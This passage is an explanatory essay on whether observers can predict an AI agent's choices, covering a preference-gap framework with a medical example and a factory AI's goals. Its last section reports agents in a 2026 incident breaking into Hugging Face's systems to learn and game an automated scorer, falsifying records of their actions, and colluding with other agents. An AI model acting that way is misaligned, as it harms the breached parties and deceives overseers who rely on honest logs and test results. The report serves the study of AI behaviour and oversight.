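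Bellot and colleagues start with generous assumptions. The agent acts as if it has a world model, a picture of what causes what. This model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed the agent, a condition called grounding. The agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and the observer can see the utility of each outcome.

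Even so, several world models may fit the record equally well and recommend different decisions in a new environment. To compare two decisions, d and d*, Bellot and colleagues use the preference gap

Δ = E[Y | d] − E[Y | d*],

where Y is the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's own model supplies both expectations. The gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observer considers every model that fits the record and finds the lowest gap that any of them allows. If even that is above zero, all the models favour d over d*, and she can be sure that the agent won't choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

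The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the record, two patients in five have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that reading.

The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though A seems the obvious choice for the AI, because the record doesn't show how the other three fifths of patients would respond to either treatment if a drug gave them this reading. In the worst case for A, A would work for none of them and B would work for all of them. A would then work for 40% of all patients and B for 20% + 60% = 80%, a gap of −0.4 for A over B. In the worst case for B, B would work for only 20% of all patients and A would work for everyone, a gap of −0.8 for B over A. Both guaranteed gaps are below zero,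 so neither treatment is certain to do better. The AI's model could match either case and still fit everything in the record.

The record does help her, because without it both guaranteed gaps would be −1. It would help more if the reading were already common. If nine in ten patients had it, and the treatments worked for them at the same rates as before, A would work for at least 90% of patients and B for at most 45% + 10% = 55%. The lowest possible gap for A over B would be 0.35, so she could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose B. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the possibilities.

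If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed, but nobody can specify how, the observer can't use any record to rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions. Partial information helps somewhat. Suppose the AI moves from mostly young patients to older ones, and the observer knows only that 90% of the new patients have the reading, compared with 40% of the previous ones. She can then guarantee a gap of at least −0.55 for A over B, but still only −1 for B over A.

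### If the agent may be incompetent

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent. In the example with the second drug, the guarantees become weaker:

| What the observer assumes | Guaranteed gap, A over B | Guaranteed gap, B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the familiar environment are right, and she knows its goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
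| It pursues a substitute goal, which it achieves in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a substitute goal with an unknown link to health | −1 | −1 |

An observer who assumes no competence loses even these weak guarantees. If the AI's beliefs about its treatments could be completely wrong, the recorded results would no longer limit what it might expect from the treatments, and both guaranteed gaps would fall to −1. If it didn't reliably choose what it thought was best, she couldn't predict its choice even by reading its world model. Bellot and colleagues consider a milder case, in which the AI notices a difference between two decisions only if the difference exceeds some threshold. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the lowest gap exceeds that threshold.

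The last row of the table describes someone who thinks an AI has a strange final goal but doesn't know which one. That belief doesn't help them predict which treatment the AI will choose. If they knew the goal was silence, they could predict a good deal about the factory, because they would know what the AI will try to bring about.

The medical example also shows how a prediction about outcomes can fail. Suppose that, among patients taking the second drug, A would work for 80% and B for 20%, but in the AI's model those figures are 40% and 80%. Both sets of figures fit the record. The AI wants healthy patients and reasons correctly from its model, so it chooses B, and only 20% of the patients recover. Similarly, Yudkowsky's friend had to know the city as well as want to reach the airport, and driving well in one city doesn't show that he knows another.

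### Doing without the word "irrational"

An observer can make all of these predictions without deciding whether the AI's final goal is irrational. Bostrom mentions this as a reason to focus on intelligence when predicting what a system will do. He accepts that it can matter whether behaviour is prudent or morally justified, but warns that a system can fail such standards and still be very powerful. If the engineer decides that no intelligent machine could want anything as senseless as silence, she won't be prepared when the AI defends its pause.

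One could go further and stop calling machines irrational altogether. When people call a friend irrational, they often mean that his actions conflict with what he feels he wants, and they want to help him. With a factory's AI, they mainly care about what it does to the factory. On this view, an AI's goals are the events it tends to bring about across many different circumstances. If it runs the line perfectly on most nights and jams it on others, it has a peculiar goal that includes the jams, and there is no further question of whether it is irrational.

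This view works well for complaints about final goals. An AI that wants silence will pursue it the same way whether or not silence is worth wanting, unless more intelligent agents reliably give up worthless goals, which nobody has shown.

Predicting an AI's behavior from its apparent goals works less well when the AI makes mistakes. Suppose an AI jams a factory's production line, and an engineer wants to know whether this will happen again. If the AI wanted the jam, it will probably cause another, and a more capable version might be better at it. If it misread a faulty sensor, replacing the sensor should solve the problem, and a more capable version might notice the fault by itself. If the jam was a random slip, most copies of the AI wouldn't repeat it when given the same data. However, repeated runs can't distinguish a goal from a mistake that the AI makes every time.

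The engineer could use the rule "the AI jams the line when this sensor fails" to predict the next jam without calling it irrational or a mistake, but only after she has found the pattern. After a single jam, she has to guess which future nights will be like that one, and her guess depends on whether she thinks the AI was trying to jam the line. She therefore still needs to distinguish what the AI aims at from what it gets wrong.

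### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them. This differs from the obvious guess, which is that they wanted to steal the answers to their tests. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

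The two explanations predict different things. If the agents had wanted the answers, putting those answers out of reach would have removed their reason for the attack, but if they had wanted to understand the scorer, they would still have had a reason to look for information about it.

The investigators had much more evidence than the engineer has in her log. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and tens of thousands of messages between agents. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were less likely to be looking for a proper solution. Some tried to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which is some reason to take that reasoning at face value.

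But the investigators couldn't read most of this material themselves. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and checked what they could by hand. These agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators didn't catch the model lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one of them half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". They thought doing the work by hand would have been impossible in the six days they spent at OpenAI.

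About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found cases that were small and obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Even if their reading is right, understanding the scorer was an instrumental goal, which the agents pursued in order to pass. It is less clear what else they wanted. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that gave the others useful information. An observer who assumed that each agent wanted only to pass its own test would not have predicted this. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but they didn't investigate whether this explained the inclination.

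Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. For now, the findings give some reason to expect similar agents to look for ways to fool a scorer when they face impossible tasks. The findings are a much weaker guide to what the agents would do in work without a scorer.
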